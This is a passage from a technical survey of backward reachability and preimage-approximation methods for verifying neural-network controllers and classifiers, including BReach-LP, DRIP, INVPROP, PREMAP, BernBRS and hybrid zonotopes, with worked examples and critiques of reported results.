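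They tested both algorithms on a double integrator, a plant whose state is a position and a velocity and whose command is an acceleration. The controller had two hidden layers of five ReLU neurons and imitated an optimisation-based controller. They measured error as the excess area of the last box divided by the area of the smallest box around the true set, which they estimated by simulation. The error was 21.96 for BReach-LP, which took 1.35 seconds, and 2.74 for ReBReach-LP, which took 3.38 seconds. ReBReach-LP's last box therefore still had 3.74 times the area of the smallest box. The claim that the second pass reduces conservativeness by up to 88% comes from this comparison of the two errors.

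HyBReach-LP, from the longer paper by Rober and colleagues, applies the multi-step constraints during the first pass, so it needs no second one. They also sped up all three algorithms by reusing the structure of the linear programs and by skipping any program that could not enlarge the box already found. On the same double integrator they report:

| Algorithm | Error at the last step | Time with both savings |
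|---|---|---|
| BReach-LP | 24.5 | 0.86 s |
| HyBReach-LP | 4.68 | 0.84 s |
| ReBReach-LP | 2.97 | 1.43 s |

They recommend HyBReach-LP, which removes most of the error at no extra cost.

The same paper replaces the uniform grid with guided partitioning. The program first simulates randomly chosen states and draws a box around those that reach the target. Splitting inside this box is pointless because the final answer must cover all of it. The program therefore keeps splitting whichever piece extends furthest beyond the box, and stops splitting a piece once the linear constraints show that no state in it can reach the target. In about 2 seconds, guided partitioning reached the smallest error the method could achieve, while a uniform 12-by-12 grid had not reached it after 5 seconds.

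That smallest error was not zero, and further splitting did not reduce it. Rober, Everett and colleagues (2022), in *A Hybrid Partitioning Strategy for Backward Reachability of Neural Feedback Loops*, traced this to the later steps. Splitting tightens the command bounds at the step the program is working on, but the bounds for each later step must hold over that step's whole box. Rectangles that the program could rotate fit better but also reached a limit.

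HyBReach-LP+ also splits the target and works backward from each part separately. Smaller targets give smaller boxes, and so tighter bounds, at every step. Averaged over five random targets with a five-step horizon, the error was nearly ten times lower than with either kind of splitting alone for the same computing time. With 16 target parts and nine pieces per step, the error approached zero.

### Polytopes and repeated relaxation

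Everett, Bunel and Omidshafiei (2022), in *DRIP*, made two changes to the basic method. The first is to bound the dangerous states with a polytope whose faces come from the target. Write the target as {y : Hy ≤ h}, and suppose the verifier has found a matrix M and a vector n such that

Mx + n ≤ H f(x)

for every x in the current region. Any state in the region that enters the target satisfies H f(x) ≤ h, and hence Mx ≤ h − n. Each face of the target thus gives one inequality that cuts the region down, and no linear program is needed to find it.

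The second change is to repeat the relaxation over the smaller region. The bounds are usually tighter there, so they shrink it further. DRIP keeps the old inequalities at every pass, so the region never grows, and it always contains the true set. In the running example, the first relaxation gives the interval from −2 to −8/9. The neuron is off everywhere in this interval, so a second relaxation gives the exact answer, −2 to −4/3.

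Earlier methods relaxed the network only over boxes, so they would have to enlarge a polytope to a box before each pass. DRIP avoids this by adding a linear layer. Every point of a polytope is a weighted average of its corners, so the layer can compute the point from the weights, and the verifier then bounds the network over all possible weights.

With the same double integrator and controller, over five steps and without splitting, DRIP's error was 371 times lower than BReach-LP's at a similar runtime of about 0.3 seconds. The comparison did not include HyBReach-LP+. In the worst case, the number of faces on DRIP's sets can grow exponentially with the number of steps, and the number of corners can grow even faster. BReach-LP avoids this by using boxes. Both plants in DRIP's experiments have only two state variables.

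Later methods have surpassed these results, notably INVPROP (2023), which uses the target set to tighten the relaxation inside the network, and Akinwande and colleagues' FaBRIC, which handles nonlinear plants.

### The obstacle example

Rober and colleagues use the example of the robot that passes above or below an obstacle to argue for working backward. The robot's state is its position in the plane, and a network with two hidden layers of ten neurons sets its velocity. The obstacle is a square of side 2 around the origin, and the robot starts somewhere in a square of side 1 centred at (−5, 0).

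Over nine steps, the forward method took 0.5 seconds and the backward method, BReach-LP, took 2.35 seconds. The forward method's boxes spread to cover both routes and the obstacle between them. BReach-LP's boxes stayed close to the obstacle and never touched the starting square, which proves that the robot avoids the obstacle for those nine steps. When the robot starts around (−5, 1) instead, every trajectory passes above the obstacle and the forward method succeeds too.

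The forward method already split the starting square into a 4-by-4 grid and analysed the parts separately. Rober and colleagues argue that a finer grid would work only if the cuts fell exactly along the line where the network switches between the two routes, which may be hard to arrange.

That reply is too strong for a fixed horizon. The closed loop is continuous, so trajectories that start close enough together remain close for nine steps. The backward run proves that every trajectory misses the obstacle, and because the starting square is closed and bounded, they all miss it by at least some positive distance. If the parts are small enough, the forward boxes stay within that distance of the true trajectories and also miss the obstacle, even when a part straddles the dividing line. The objection still applies to the amount of computation, since trajectories on either side of the line move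 apart and a longer horizon therefore needs smaller parts near it.

The advantage also reverses when trajectories merge instead of separating. In the earlier loop f(x) = 4 − 0.5|x|, the states with |x| between 3.8 and 4.2 enter the obstacle, which spans 1.9 to 2.1, in one step. A backward method that encloses these states in a single interval gets −4.2 to 4.2, so it raises a false alarm for the starting states from 1 to 1.2. Forward intervals from those starting states run from 3.4 to 3.5, then from 2.25 to 2.3, and eventually settle around 8/3 without touching the obstacle.

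Mitchell proved that backward and forward analysis give the same answer over a bounded horizon when the sets are exact. When one convex set approximates the states at each step, either direction can be less conservative. Backward analysis is less conservative where trajectories from the starting set separate around an obstacle, and forward analysis is less conservative where separate groups of states lead to the same place.

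### A nonlinear robot and a flaw in its controller

Rober and colleagues developed BReach-MILP for nonlinear plants, where linear programs no longer suffice. It encloses the plant's equations between piecewise-linear bounds and represents the network exactly, using a binary variable for whether each ReLU neuron is on or off. A mixed-integer solver then finds the smallest and largest value of each state variable. Because the network is represented exactly, it no longer contributes any error, but the mixed-integer problems are much harder to solve than linear programs.

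BReach-MILP therefore normally goes back one step at a time, and the error of each box carries over to the next. It can also treat several steps as one larger problem. In one test, doing this after every third ordinary step gave tighter boxes.

Rober and colleagues applied the method to a robot whose speed and heading are set by a network with three hidden layers of ten neurons. The robot again started to the left of the obstacle, and the backward boxes for nine steps did not touch the starting set, which proves safety over those nine steps. But the boxes moved steadily to the right, away from the obstacle, which meant that some states to the right of the obstacle lead into it.

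The cause was the way the network represents angles. Headings ran from 0 to 2π, and both ends of this range point right. In the training data, headings were near 0 just above the horizontal axis and near 2π just below it. A ReLU network is continuous, so somewhere between these two regions it must output π, which points left, straight at the obstacle. If headings had run from −π to π, the same flaw would have appeared on the left, where the robot starts, and the system would have been unsafe.

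### From a finite run to all time

The runs described so far cover a fixed number of steps. In an appendix, Rober and colleagues give a lemma that can remove this limit. Let P(k) be the set of states that the controller drives into the target T in exactly k steps, with P(0) = T, and let Q(k) be a computed box that contains P(k). If the box Q(m) lies inside the true set P(j) for some m > j, then the union of P(j) and the boxes Q(j+1), …, Q(m) contains P(k) for every k ≥ j.

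This holds because P(m) lies inside Q(m), and therefore inside P(j). Taking preimages repeatedly shows that P(m+1) lies inside P(j+1), P(m+2) inside P(j+2), and so on, so each later set lies inside the one m − j steps closer to the target. Applying this repeatedly shows that, for any k > m, P(k) lies inside one of the sets from P(j+1) to P(m), which the boxes cover.

The printed lemma also includes the claim that the union contains all later *boxes*. The proof does not establish this claim, which is not necessarily true because a later box could be looser than an earlier one. Covering the true sets is enough for safety.

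The condition that P(j) is a true set matters more, because comparing Q(m) with an earlier box instead can make an unsafe state count as safe. In the running example, the BReach-LP interval for one step runs from −2 to −0.889. It contains the exact interval for two steps, −1.333 to −0.889, which a more refined method could find. If that were enough to stop, every state above −0.889 would count as safe from the target, including −0.8, which moves to −1.2, −1.8 and then −2.7, inside the target.

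Comparing with an earlier box is sound for plain BReach-LP because each of its boxes contains every state that leads into any part of the previous box. ReBReach-LP and HyBReach-LP lose this property when they require states to continue to the original target. With those methods, the safe choice is j = 0, because T is the only true set that the user knows exactly.

The simplest case is j = 0 and m = 1. If the box of one-step predecessors lies inside T, then every state that leads to T in one step is already in T, so no trajectory can enter T from outside. The set of states outside T is therefore invariant. This is the fixpoint check for unsafe states, which here succeeds after one round. The paper's corollary calls T itself invariant, but a system that starts in T may leave it. The argument depends, as before, on the search region containing all possible previous states.

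Rober and colleagues used this case in their largest experiment, a quadrotor with three position and three velocity variables. They modelled it as three double integrators and trained a controller with two hidden layers of 20 neurons to steer around an obstacle. They computed all six steps of the horizon, although they could have stopped after the first because its box lay inside the target.

With a uniform grid, verification needed five divisions per variable and took 3,796 seconds. Reusing the structure of the linear programs cut the time to 2,064 seconds, and skipping unnecessary programs cut it to 1,365 seconds. Guided partitioning with 750 pieces cut it to 28 seconds.

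The target in this experiment limits velocity as well as position, and contains only states in which each velocity component is between −1 and 1. The certificate therefore does not rule out a quadrotor crossing the obstacle at a sideways speed of 1.5. To cover every collision, the target would have to include all speeds the vehicle can reach.

Everett and colleagues applied the same corollary to the linear ground robot. They split the obstacle into four parts and ran 15 rounds of refinement, after which the polytope of one-step predecessors lay inside the obstacle. This proves that a robot starting anywhere outside the obstacle is never inside it at a sampling instant. The earlier result for this controller covered one starting square and nine steps. The robot with speed and heading commands has no such certificate, and its backward boxes extend outside the obstacle.

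### Rounding the states of an aircraft controller

Bounding the network is unnecessary if it can receive only finitely many inputs. In *Verifying Low dimensional Input Neural Networks via Input Quantization* (2021), Jia and Rinard rounded the inputs of the ACAS Xu networks and verified the outputs by running the networks on every possible rounded input. Like most earlier verification research on these networks, this establishes only output safety. Bak and Tran extended the idea to the closed loop in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe* (2022).

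The system they studied has 45 networks, each with six layers of 50 neurons, which compress a large table of advisories by a factor of 1,000. Every second, the system selects a network based on its previous advisory and the time until the two aircraft lose vertical separation. The network advises no turn, or a left or right turn of 1.5 or 3 degrees per second. An encounter starts with the aircraft more than 60,760 feet apart and counts as a collision if they come within 500 feet horizontally with no vertical separation.

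Bak and Tran altered the controller by rounding the relative position, the aircraft's heading and both speeds to a grid before each call to a network. They left the networks themselves unchanged. Their program divides all collision states into small polytopes and labels each with the advisory that could have led to it. It then works backward as follows:

1. It runs the motion back by one second. The aircraft's motion is linear while an advisory lasts, so this step is exact.
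2. It lists the grid cells that the resulting set touches and runs the networks on each.
3. It keeps the cells for which a network gives the advisory on the label, and repeats the process from there.

If the program keeps a cell that lies entirely beyond 60,760 feet, the rounded system can go from a permitted start to a collision. If the program finds no more predecessors anywhere, the rounded system is safe with no time limit. Bak and Tran note that a backward path could in theory continue forever without reaching a permitted start, but they never saw this happen. The program only runs the networks, so their size and architecture do not matter.

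The proof failed over the full range of speeds the system was designed for. Bak and Tran then made the grid finer until they found encounters in which the original networks, without any rounding, also led to a collision. They assumed perfect sensors, an aircraft that obeys every advisory immediately, and an intruder that flies straight at constant speed, so sensor noise, pilot delay and evasive intruders cannot explain the failures.

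One such encounter is enough to show that these networks do not guarantee safety under their design conditions, but not that the original table or later versions of ACAS Xu are unsafe. Rober and colleagues object that rounding can change a controller's behaviour and that the method does not handle continuous commands. The counterexamples also occur with the unrounded networks, so neither objection weakens them.

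The first objection does apply to the positive result, in which Bak and Tran proved the rounded system safe under stricter limits on the controlled aircraft's speed. That proof covers a controller that includes the rounding step, so an operator who wanted to rely on it would have to install the rounding in the aircraft too. The proof also checks for collisions only once per second.

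## Approximating the preimage of a network, 2023 to 2026

The methods of 2021 and 2022 mostly enclosed the dangerous states at each step in one box or polytope. Starting in 2023, several groups instead approximated the preimage of a network with many small polytopes, whose union either lies inside the preimage or contains it. They built on CROWN and related verifiers, which run fast on graphics processors.

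### From affine bounds to polytopes

Suppose the target is a polyhedron, and write each of its inequalities as g(x) ≥ 0, where g(x) depends on the network's output for input x. Over a stated input region, the verifier finds affine functions l and u with

l(x) ≤ g(x) ≤ u(x).

If l(x) ≥ 0 for every inequality, x leads into the target, so the inputs that meet this condition form an inner polytope. If u(x) < 0 for at least one inequality, x misses the target, so the inputs with u(x) ≥ 0 for every inequality form an outer polytope.

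For example, let a network with two inputs compute y = x2 − ReLU(x1), let both inputs range from −1 to 1, and let the target be y ≥ 0. The true preimage is x2 ≥ 0 on the left half of the input square and x2 ≥ x1 on the right half, with a total area of 1.5.

The neuron's input ranges from −1 to 1, so ReLU(x1) lies between 0 and the line (x1 + 1)/2. The upper bound gives the inner polytope x2 ≥ (x1 + 1)/2, with area 1, and the lower bound gives the outer polytope x2 ≥ 0, with area 2. The inner polytope omits (0, 0.3), where the output is 0.3, and the outer polytope includes (0.5, 0.2), where the output is −0.3.

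Cutting the square at x1 = 0 and computing the bounds separately on each half makes both bounds exact, because the neuron is off throughout the left half and on throughout the right half. Cutting at x2 = 0 is less useful because the neuron's range stays the same. The inner area remains 1, but the outer area can still shrink because any line a·x1 with a between 0 and 1 is a valid lower bound on ReLU(x1). Choosing a = 1 in the top half and a = 0 in the bottom half makes the outer set exact.

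| Split | Inner area | True area | Outer area |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1.5 | 2 |
| At x1 = 0 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| At x2 = 0, best slopes | 1 | 1.5 | 1.5 |

The cut at x1 = 0 is both an input split, which halves the range of one input, and a neuron split, which separates the inputs that turn a neuron on from those that turn it off. In larger networks, the two kinds of split usually produce different cuts.

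### INVPROP: using the target to tighten the bounds

The quality of the polytopes depends on how tightly the program bounds each neuron's range. Ordinary verifiers compute these bounds from the input region alone. In backward analysis that region is often the whole permitted state space, so the bounds are very loose. *Provably Bounding Neural Network Preimages* (Kotha, Brix et al., 2023) introduced INVPROP, which also uses the target set to compute them.

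Using the input region and the target together can bound a neuron's input more tightly than using either alone. In the network y = ReLU(x) + ReLU(x + 1), with inputs from −2 to 2 and the target 1 ≤ y ≤ 1.02, the input region alone limits the first neuron's input, x, to between −2 and 2, and the target alone limits it to at most 1.02. Together they limit it to between 0 and 0.01, because y is below 1 when x is negative and equals 2x + 1 otherwise.

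To find a lower bound on x, INVPROP minimises

x + γ(1 − y)

over the whole input region, for some number γ ≥ 0. If x leads into the target, then 1 − y is zero or negative, so the added term cannot raise the total above x. The minimum is therefore a valid lower bound on x for every γ. In this example, the straight lines above the two ReLUs give y ≤ 1.25(x + 2). With γ = 0, which ignores the target, the resulting bound is −2. It rises to −1.6 for γ = 0.4 and to −1.2 for γ = 0.8, then falls again for larger γ.

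The upper end is easier to bound. ReLU(z) is never less than z, so y is at least 2x + 1, which gives x ≤ 0.01. Relaxing the neurons again over the smaller range from −1.2 to 0.01 moves the lower end to about −0.014, and another round moves it to −0.004.

A full network has many neurons, and a linear-programming solver would need two runs for each. INVPROP avoids the solver by working with the dual problem, whose variables are the adjustable slopes of the lower lines and multipliers such as γ. For any permitted values, a formula gives a valid lower bound after one backward pass through the layers. Gradient ascent then improves the values. INVPROP can therefore stop at any point and still have a valid bound, whereas a linear-programming solver would normally have to finish first.

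Because the target affects every layer, tightening the bounds on a late neuron can help tighten those on an early one. INVPROP therefore goes through all the layers repeatedly, and its computing time grows with the square of the network's depth.

### What lies behind "2,500 times tighter"

Kotha and colleagues report that INVPROP's sets are over 2,500 times tighter than those of earlier work and that it is 2.5 times faster. Both figures come from the double integrator, ten steps back from an obstacle. They divided the volume of each computed set by the volume of the true one, estimating both from a million samples. The ratio was 4,021 for ReBReach-LP and 1.46 for INVPROP, a factor of about 2,750. ReBReach-LP took 42.9 seconds and INVPROP took 17.9, a factor of 2.4.

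The comparison is for the tenth step, after ReBReach-LP's errors had built up over all ten. INVPROP avoided much of this build-up by joining ten copies of the closed loop into one 21-layer network and working from the original obstacle. It also described each set with 40 half-planes, whereas ReBReach-LP used boxes. Repeatedly tightening the neuron ranges contributed more to the gain than the half-planes did, reducing the set's volume by four orders of magnitude.

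The comparison leaves out HyBReach-LP+, which had already reduced the same kind of error by splitting the target, and DRIP, whose implementation became numerically unstable over ten steps. The factor of 2,500 is therefore the advantage over one earlier method on one small problem.

For the quadrotor with six state variables, the paper claims that INVPROP produces a set 257 times smaller and runs 3.29 times faster. In its table, the volume falls from 0.064 to 0.0000249 and the time from 662 to 214 seconds, which are factors of about 2,570 and 3.1. INVPROP's set is clearly smaller and its run clearly faster by either the claimed factors or the table, but at least one of the two contains an error.

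A single convex set also cannot fit a nonconvex preimage exactly. In a test on a two-input classifier with such a preimage, a mixed-integer solver that represented the network exactly took 1,562 seconds and still produced a single set 1.47 times too large. INVPROP's single set was 4.39 times too large after 4 seconds, but splitting the input region into four parts reduced this to 1.14 times after 12 seconds.

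### PREMAP: deciding where to split

*PREMAP* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) extended the group's earlier inner approximation method to outer approximation and improved how it chooses splits. PREMAP starts with one polytope for the whole input region, then repeatedly picks a region, splits it in two and computes a new polytope for each part. The result is a union of non-overlapping polytopes.

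PREMAP first picks the region with the largest estimated gap between the polytope and the true preimage. To estimate the gap for an inner approximation, it draws random points in each region, counts those that lead into the target but lie outside the polytope, and scales the count by the region's volume.

To choose which input to split, PREMAP tries halving each one and scores the resulting polytopes. Scoring by volume alone works badly at first because the inner polytopes are often all empty, so every candidate scores zero. The improved score also measures how far each sample is from satisfying the polytope's inequalities. For inner sets, this reduced the number of polytopes by an average of 43.6% and the computing time by 51.0% across the control networks.

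Splitting inputs becomes impractical for images, which have hundreds of inputs. For these, PREMAP splits on neurons, choosing a neuron that divides the region's samples as evenly as possible between on and off. It can then use the neuron's exact formula on each side.

A neuron beyond the first layer may switch along a bent surface, so no single flat boundary can match it. Zhang and colleagues set the boundary with any affine function between the lower and upper bounds on the neuron's input. This keeps the two polytopes from overlapping, but an inner approximation needs a stricter condition. The "off" formula is valid only where the neuron is off, so its polytope must lie where the upper bound on the neuron's input is at most zero. Similarly, the "on" polytope must lie where the lower bound is at least zero. Neither polytope can cover the strip between these two regions.

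After each split, PREMAP adjusts the slopes of the lower lines to enlarge the inner polytope or shrink the outer one. A small change in slope usually leaves the sample count unchanged, so PREMAP replaces the count with a smooth approximation that has useful gradients. It also adds multipliers, similar to INVPROP's γ, that use the information from a neuron split to tighten the bounds on the rest of the network. In a test where every pixel of a digit image could change by up to 0.09, these multipliers raised the estimated coverage of the inner set from 16.5% to 75.1%. They made almost no difference to outer sets.

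PREMAP stops when the estimated volume of its approximation reaches a chosen percentage of the true preimage's volume, or after a set number of splits. Typical targets are 75% or 90% for inner approximations and 125% or 110% for outer ones.

### A proven polytope and an estimated coverage

PREMAP uses samples only to guide the search and determine when to stop. It defines each inner polytope using affine bounds that hold for every input in the region, sampled or not. If the samples are unrepresentative, PREMAP may split in the wrong places or stop too early, but the polytopes it finds are still valid.

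A statement such as "the polytopes cover 90% of the preimage" is only an estimate, because it relies on two estimated volumes. In one test, an established verifier could not decide whether a digit image keeps its label when every pixel changes by up to 0.04. PREMAP produced two polytopes for the same region in 3 seconds, with an estimated coverage of 100%. That estimate alone does not prove that every image in the region keeps its label. Even if 10,000 samples all fall inside the polytopes, the polytopes could still miss up to about 0.03% of the region at 95% confidence, and that part could contain a counterexample.

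Proving complete coverage requires a separate check that the polytopes leave no gap. The fixpoint check of the backward recursion is such a test, so sampling cannot replace it.

### PREMAP against INVPROP, and a faster successor

On a parking task with two inputs, INVPROP produced slightly tighter outer sets than PREMAP and took less time. PREMAP did better on most of the larger control networks. For a network with two layers of 256 neurons that flies an aircraft in formation, PREMAP's inner set reached 76.5% coverage in 13 seconds, while INVPROP, adapted to produce inner sets, reached 44.1% in 361 seconds.

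Zhang and colleagues conclude that PREMAP is more precise and faster than INVPROP on all the control networks, but their result for a controller that balances a pole on a cart is less clear. INVPROP's outer set was 1.12 times the true volume, and PREMAP's was 1.24 times. PREMAP stopped after 6 seconds, as soon as it met its goal of 1.25, while INVPROP ran for 225 seconds. Zhang and colleagues suggest combining PREMAP's splitting with INVPROP's use of the target.

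Björklund, Zaitsev and colleagues introduced PREMAP2 in *Efficient Preimage Approximation for Neural Network Certification* (2025). It computes tighter bounds than PREMAP, chooses neurons more carefully, adapts the number of samples and skips computationally intensive optimisation where it can. They report that it is at least ten times faster than PREMAP on control tasks. Unlike PREMAP, it also handles convolutional networks. It adds confidence intervals for the estimated volumes, which indicate how large the sampling error could be, but the estimated coverage is still not a proof.

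### BernBRS: polynomial activations

INVPROP and PREMAP target ReLU networks. *BernBRS* (Albool and Shoukry, 2026) instead uses networks whose neurons apply learned polynomials. It writes each polynomial in Bernstein form, which represents the polynomial on an interval as a list of coefficients. On that interval, the polynomial stays between the smallest and largest coefficients, so a program can bound it without searching for its extremes.

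For example, z² on the interval from −1 to 1 has the coefficients 1, −1, 1, which bound its value between −1 and 1, although its true range is 0 to 1. On the half from 0 to 1, the coefficients are 0, 0, 1, which give the exact range. These coefficients never decrease, which proves that z² never decreases on this half.

BernBRS encloses each activation between two parallel lines. When it combines these lines through the layers, the lower and upper bounds on each target inequality also have the same slope and differ only by a constant. If the target is Hy ≤ h, one calculation therefore gives

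L(x) ≤ Hf(x) ≤ U(x).

The inputs with U(x) ≤ h belong to the inner set, and those with L(x) ≤ h belong to the outer set. PREMAP needs a separate run for each set.

The constant difference between U and L is a sum with one term per neuron, so BernBRS can compute each neuron's contribution. Halving a neuron's interval reduces its term to about a quarter. BernBRS compares this gain with the estimated gain from halving an input's interval and makes the split with the larger gain. In networks with many inputs, it can also restrict several neurons to the narrow ranges where nearly all their values lie. For p neurons this creates at most 2p + 1 pieces, whereas splitting each neuron's range three ways would create 3^p.

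Backward contraction then removes inputs that cannot reach the target. Suppose the target requires a1 + a2 ≤ 0.5, where a1 and a2 are activations between 0 and 1. Since a2 is at least 0, a1 can be at most 0.5. If a1 = z1² and z1 lies between 0 and 1, z1 can be at most about 0.71. This limit restricts the activations in the previous layer, and so on back to the inputs.

BernBRS inverts only the activations it has proven monotonic and leaves the ranges of other neurons unchanged. It finds each new limit on an activation's input by bisection and keeps the outer end of the last interval, so it never removes a valid input. It alternates forward bounding and backward contraction for a few rounds because each can tighten the other's bounds.

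Albool and Shoukry tested image classifiers with up to 2.3 million parameters. The inner set's average coverage of the true preimage ranged from 85% for one of the smallest networks to about 2% for one of the largest. Their baseline, a CROWN-based method given the same time, found no inner set in any of the 108 runs. They wrote this baseline themselves for Bernstein networks and did not compare BernBRS with INVPROP or PREMAP, so the result does not show which approach is best overall.

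### A running robot and a language model

Half-Cheetah is a simulated running robot with 17 state variables and six motors. Albool and Shoukry trained a controller with one hidden layer of 128 polynomial neurons, using a penalty that makes its output easier to bound. The robot fell in eight of 50 runs, and they analysed five of the falls. The target set was all states in which the robot has tipped forward by at least 1 radian.

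The simulator's equations are too complicated for BernBRS, so a separate affine approximation replaced them at each time step along the recorded fall. Up to 20 steps of controller and approximation then formed one network with 40 layers. For boxes of states up to one second before the fall, BernBRS computed which states lead to the target and which do not. The 200 runs took 12.4 hours of GPU time.

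These guarantees apply only to the affine approximation of the robot, which may predict the wrong motion when contact with the ground changes abruptly. For one fall, its predicted path deviated from the recorded states by up to 1.6 times the half-width of the smaller test box. Albool and Shoukry also describe using the original simulator to replay some of the states certified to fall, but they report no result.

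Their second case study concerns TinyBERT, a small language model they had trained to classify film reviews as positive or negative. They replaced its last block and classifier with a Bernstein network trained to imitate them. The imitation agreed with the original on 99.2% of the test sentences. For 43 sentences, they varied the 312 numbers that represent one word and kept everything else fixed. BernBRS proved that 6,320 of 6,321 substitute words leave the imitation's label unchanged.

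In tests, TinyBERT itself kept the same label for all 6,321 words, including "ruthless" in place of "brutal". However, the proof covers only the network trained to imitate TinyBERT.

### Comparing the four methods

The table gives figures from the papers' own experiments. The groups used different networks and computers, so the times show what each method has handled but not their relative speeds.

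| Method | Activations | Sets | Inputs in the experiments | Reported time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INVPROP | ReLU | outer | 2 and 6 for closed loops | 18 s and 214 s |
| PREMAP | ReLU | inner or outer, in separate runs | 2 for parking, 784 for digit images | about 1 s for parking, up to 590 s for control networks |
| PREMAP2 | ReLU, including convolutional networks | inner or outer | control tasks and images | at least 10 times faster than PREMAP on control tasks |
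| BernBRS | Bernstein polynomials | inner and outer in one run | 17 for a closed loop, up to 3,072 for images | up to 176 s per image run |

### What a step of the recursion still needs

Shrinking the safe set requires an inner approximation of the states that the closed loop sends into the previous set. PREMAP can compute such an approximation for a ReLU network, but its control experiments cover only the controller. They address the output-safety question by finding the states for which the controller gives a certain command. A linear plant can be added to the network as extra affine terms, while a nonlinear plant needs further bounds.

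The safe set also soon becomes a union of polytopes, but PREMAP accepts only one polyhedron as its target. It would have to run once for each polytope, and the polytopes would multiply with every round, as they do in the exact methods.

PREMAP's stopping rule is also unsuitable, because if each round keeps only 90% of the volume it should, about 12% remains after 20 rounds. The recursion needs only the part of the preimage that covers the previous set, so the program should keep splitting until it has covered that set or found a state that leaves the set.

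In the two-variable loop, the next state is x1' = x2 and x2' = −0.5 · ReLU(x1) + 0.25 · ReLU(−x1), and the candidate set is the square |x1| ≤ 1, |x2| ≤ 1. Over this square, the affine bounds put x2' between −0.25(x1 + 1) and 0.125(1 − x1), and so between −0.5 and 0.25. The inner polytope is therefore the whole square, and a single relaxation without any splits proves that the square is invariant.

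In the running example, where f(x) = −1.5 · ReLU(−x) and S is the interval from −2 to 2, relaxation without splits removes every state by the third round. Splitting at zero makes every round exact, but the recursion never stops. Even with exact preimages, the program must therefore find the candidate [0, 2], for which the relaxation is exact and the check succeeds.

INVPROP computes outer sets, so it can be used in the recursion for unsafe states, which requires them. It would have to go back one step at a time, using the whole previous set as its target. Its ten-step calculation targets the original obstacle instead. As with ReBReach-LP, it would therefore be unsound to stop when one computed set lies inside an earlier one. If the target is a union of sets, INVPROP again needs one run for each set.

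BernBRS can store its outer pieces as polytopes, so they can serve as targets for the next step. Its inner pieces may also include conditions on the ranges of hidden neurons, which give them curved boundaries that BernBRS does not accept as input. It converts some of these pieces to polytopes by dropping the conditions and checking that the target inequalities still hold. The others would need a further inner approximation. The Half-Cheetah model's affine approximation also changes at every step, whereas the always-recursion applies the same map f each time. An engineer would need one model with an error bound proven over the whole safe set.

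## Inner sets and nonlinear plants, 2023 to 2026

A linear plant adds no error to the backward recursion, because its equations are affine. A nonlinear plant may multiply state variables together or take their sines, so even exact preimages can have curved boundaries. Programs usually enclose each nonlinear function between piecewise-linear bounds. The gap between these bounds adds error even if the program represents the network exactly.

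Suppose the plant moves from x to x² + u, and the controller returns u = −ReLU(x). The states that enter the target [−0.5, 0.5] in one step run from about −0.707 to 1.366. For x between −2 and 2, x² lies between 2|x| − 1 and 2|x|. The outer set contains each x for which *some* value between these bounds leads into the target. It runs from −0.75 to 1.5, which is a good approximation. The inner set requires *every* value between the bounds to lead into the target, and it contains only x = −0.25 and x = 0.5 because the gap between the bounds is as wide as the target. Smaller regions give tighter bounds, and halving the region divides the gap by four.

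The recursion for safe states needs inner sets. An inner preimage of the network alone does not provide them, because the acceptable commands depend on the state. In this loop, the command −1 moves the state from 1 to 0, which is inside the target, but it would move the state from 0 to −1, which is outside. The program therefore has to treat the state, the command and the next state together.

### Hybrid zonotopes

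One way to do this is to store the whole input-output graph of the closed loop as a single set. A hybrid zonotope is the set of points

c + Gξ + Hβ,

where each entry of ξ can be any number from −1 to 1, each entry of β is either −1 or 1, and together they satisfy the equations Aξ + Bβ = b. Each choice of β gives one convex piece (possibly empty), so a set with p binary entries can have up to 2^p pieces.

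The graph of a ReLU neuron consists of the pairs (z, a) with a = ReLU(z). If z ranges from −2 to 2, the graph is two line segments that meet at the origin. One hybrid zonotope for it is

(z, a) = (ξ1 − ξ2, 1 + ξ1),

with ξ1 + ξ3 − β = −1 and ξ2 + ξ4 + β = −1.

When β = 1, the second equation forces ξ2 = −1, so z and a both equal 1 + ξ1 and range from 0 to 2. When β = −1, the first equation forces ξ1 = −1, so a = 0 and z ranges from −2 to 0.

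In the running example, the closed loop is f(x) = −1.5 · ReLU(−x), so x = −z and the next state is −1.5a. The pairs of present and next states are therefore

(x, f(x)) = (ξ2 − ξ1, −1.5 − 1.5ξ1),

with the same two equations. A backward step from [−2, 2] keeps the pairs whose second entry lies in the target, which here means ξ1 ≤ 1/3. It then drops the second entry. The remaining values of x run from −4/3 to 2, the set K(1) of the exact recursion. In general, the intersection adds equations and the projection deletes rows of the matrices, so the program never has to list the pieces.

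Xiangru Xu's group used this construction in 2023 to compute exact backward sets for ReLU controllers with linear plants. A 2024 extension to nonlinear plants enclosed the graph of the plant's dynamics in a hybrid zonotope, so the resulting backward sets were outer approximations.

### Recurrent controllers

A recurrent network keeps some memory from one step to the next. In *Forward and Backward Reachability Analysis of Closed-loop Recurrent Neural Networks*, Yuhao Zhang and Xiangru Xu use one recurrent network as the controller and another as a model of the plant, and compute exact backward sets for the combined system. Each neuron that can switch adds four continuous factors (entries of ξ), one binary factor and three equations. Two of the equations are those above, and the third links the neuron to the previous layer.

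The paper's main example has two carts connected by springs and dampers, with four state variables. The plant model has four memory units and the controller has eight. For a small box of starting states, the number of neurons that can switch grows from three at the second time point to nine at the fifth. If the starting set and the target are both boxes, the paper's formulas give an exact backward set for the fifth time point with 44 continuous factors, 9 binary factors and 31 equations. Each switching neuron doubles the number of possible pieces, so this set could have up to 512. The paper reports no running times.

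To limit the growth, Zhang and Xu let some binary factors take any value from −1 to 1. This replaces the two line segments of a neuron's graph with the triangle between their endpoints, so the result is an outer set. The user chooses how many neurons stay exact, and the program picks those with the largest triangles. A neuron with inputs from −2 to 2 has a triangle of area 2, while one with inputs from −0.1 to 3 has a triangle of area 0.15, so the program would relax the second neuron first.

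Zhang and Xu prove safety for a fixed number of time points, five in the cart example, and do not test for a fixpoint. Even comparing their backward sets would not prove permanent safety, because the sets contain states that lead to the target when the memory starts at zero, and the memory is usually nonzero after one step. A fixpoint proof would have to include the memory in the state, which in the cart example means 16 numbers instead of four.

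Even without memory, comparing two hybrid zonotopes is difficult. A point belongs to a hybrid zonotope if some choice of factors produces it, so finding a point outside the set requires showing that no choice produces it. With a fixed controller, k-induction avoids the comparison because it only searches for a trajectory that stays in S for k steps and leaves at the next. For a polyhedral S, this takes one mixed-integer problem per inequality, with new binary variables for each step.

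### BURNS: measuring the distance to failure

Sidrane and Tumova (2024), in *BURNS*, compute inner sets for nonlinear plants. They believe theirs is the first algorithm to do so for loops with neural controllers. It works as follows:

1. It samples states and simulates them until it finds one that reaches the goal after the stated number of steps.
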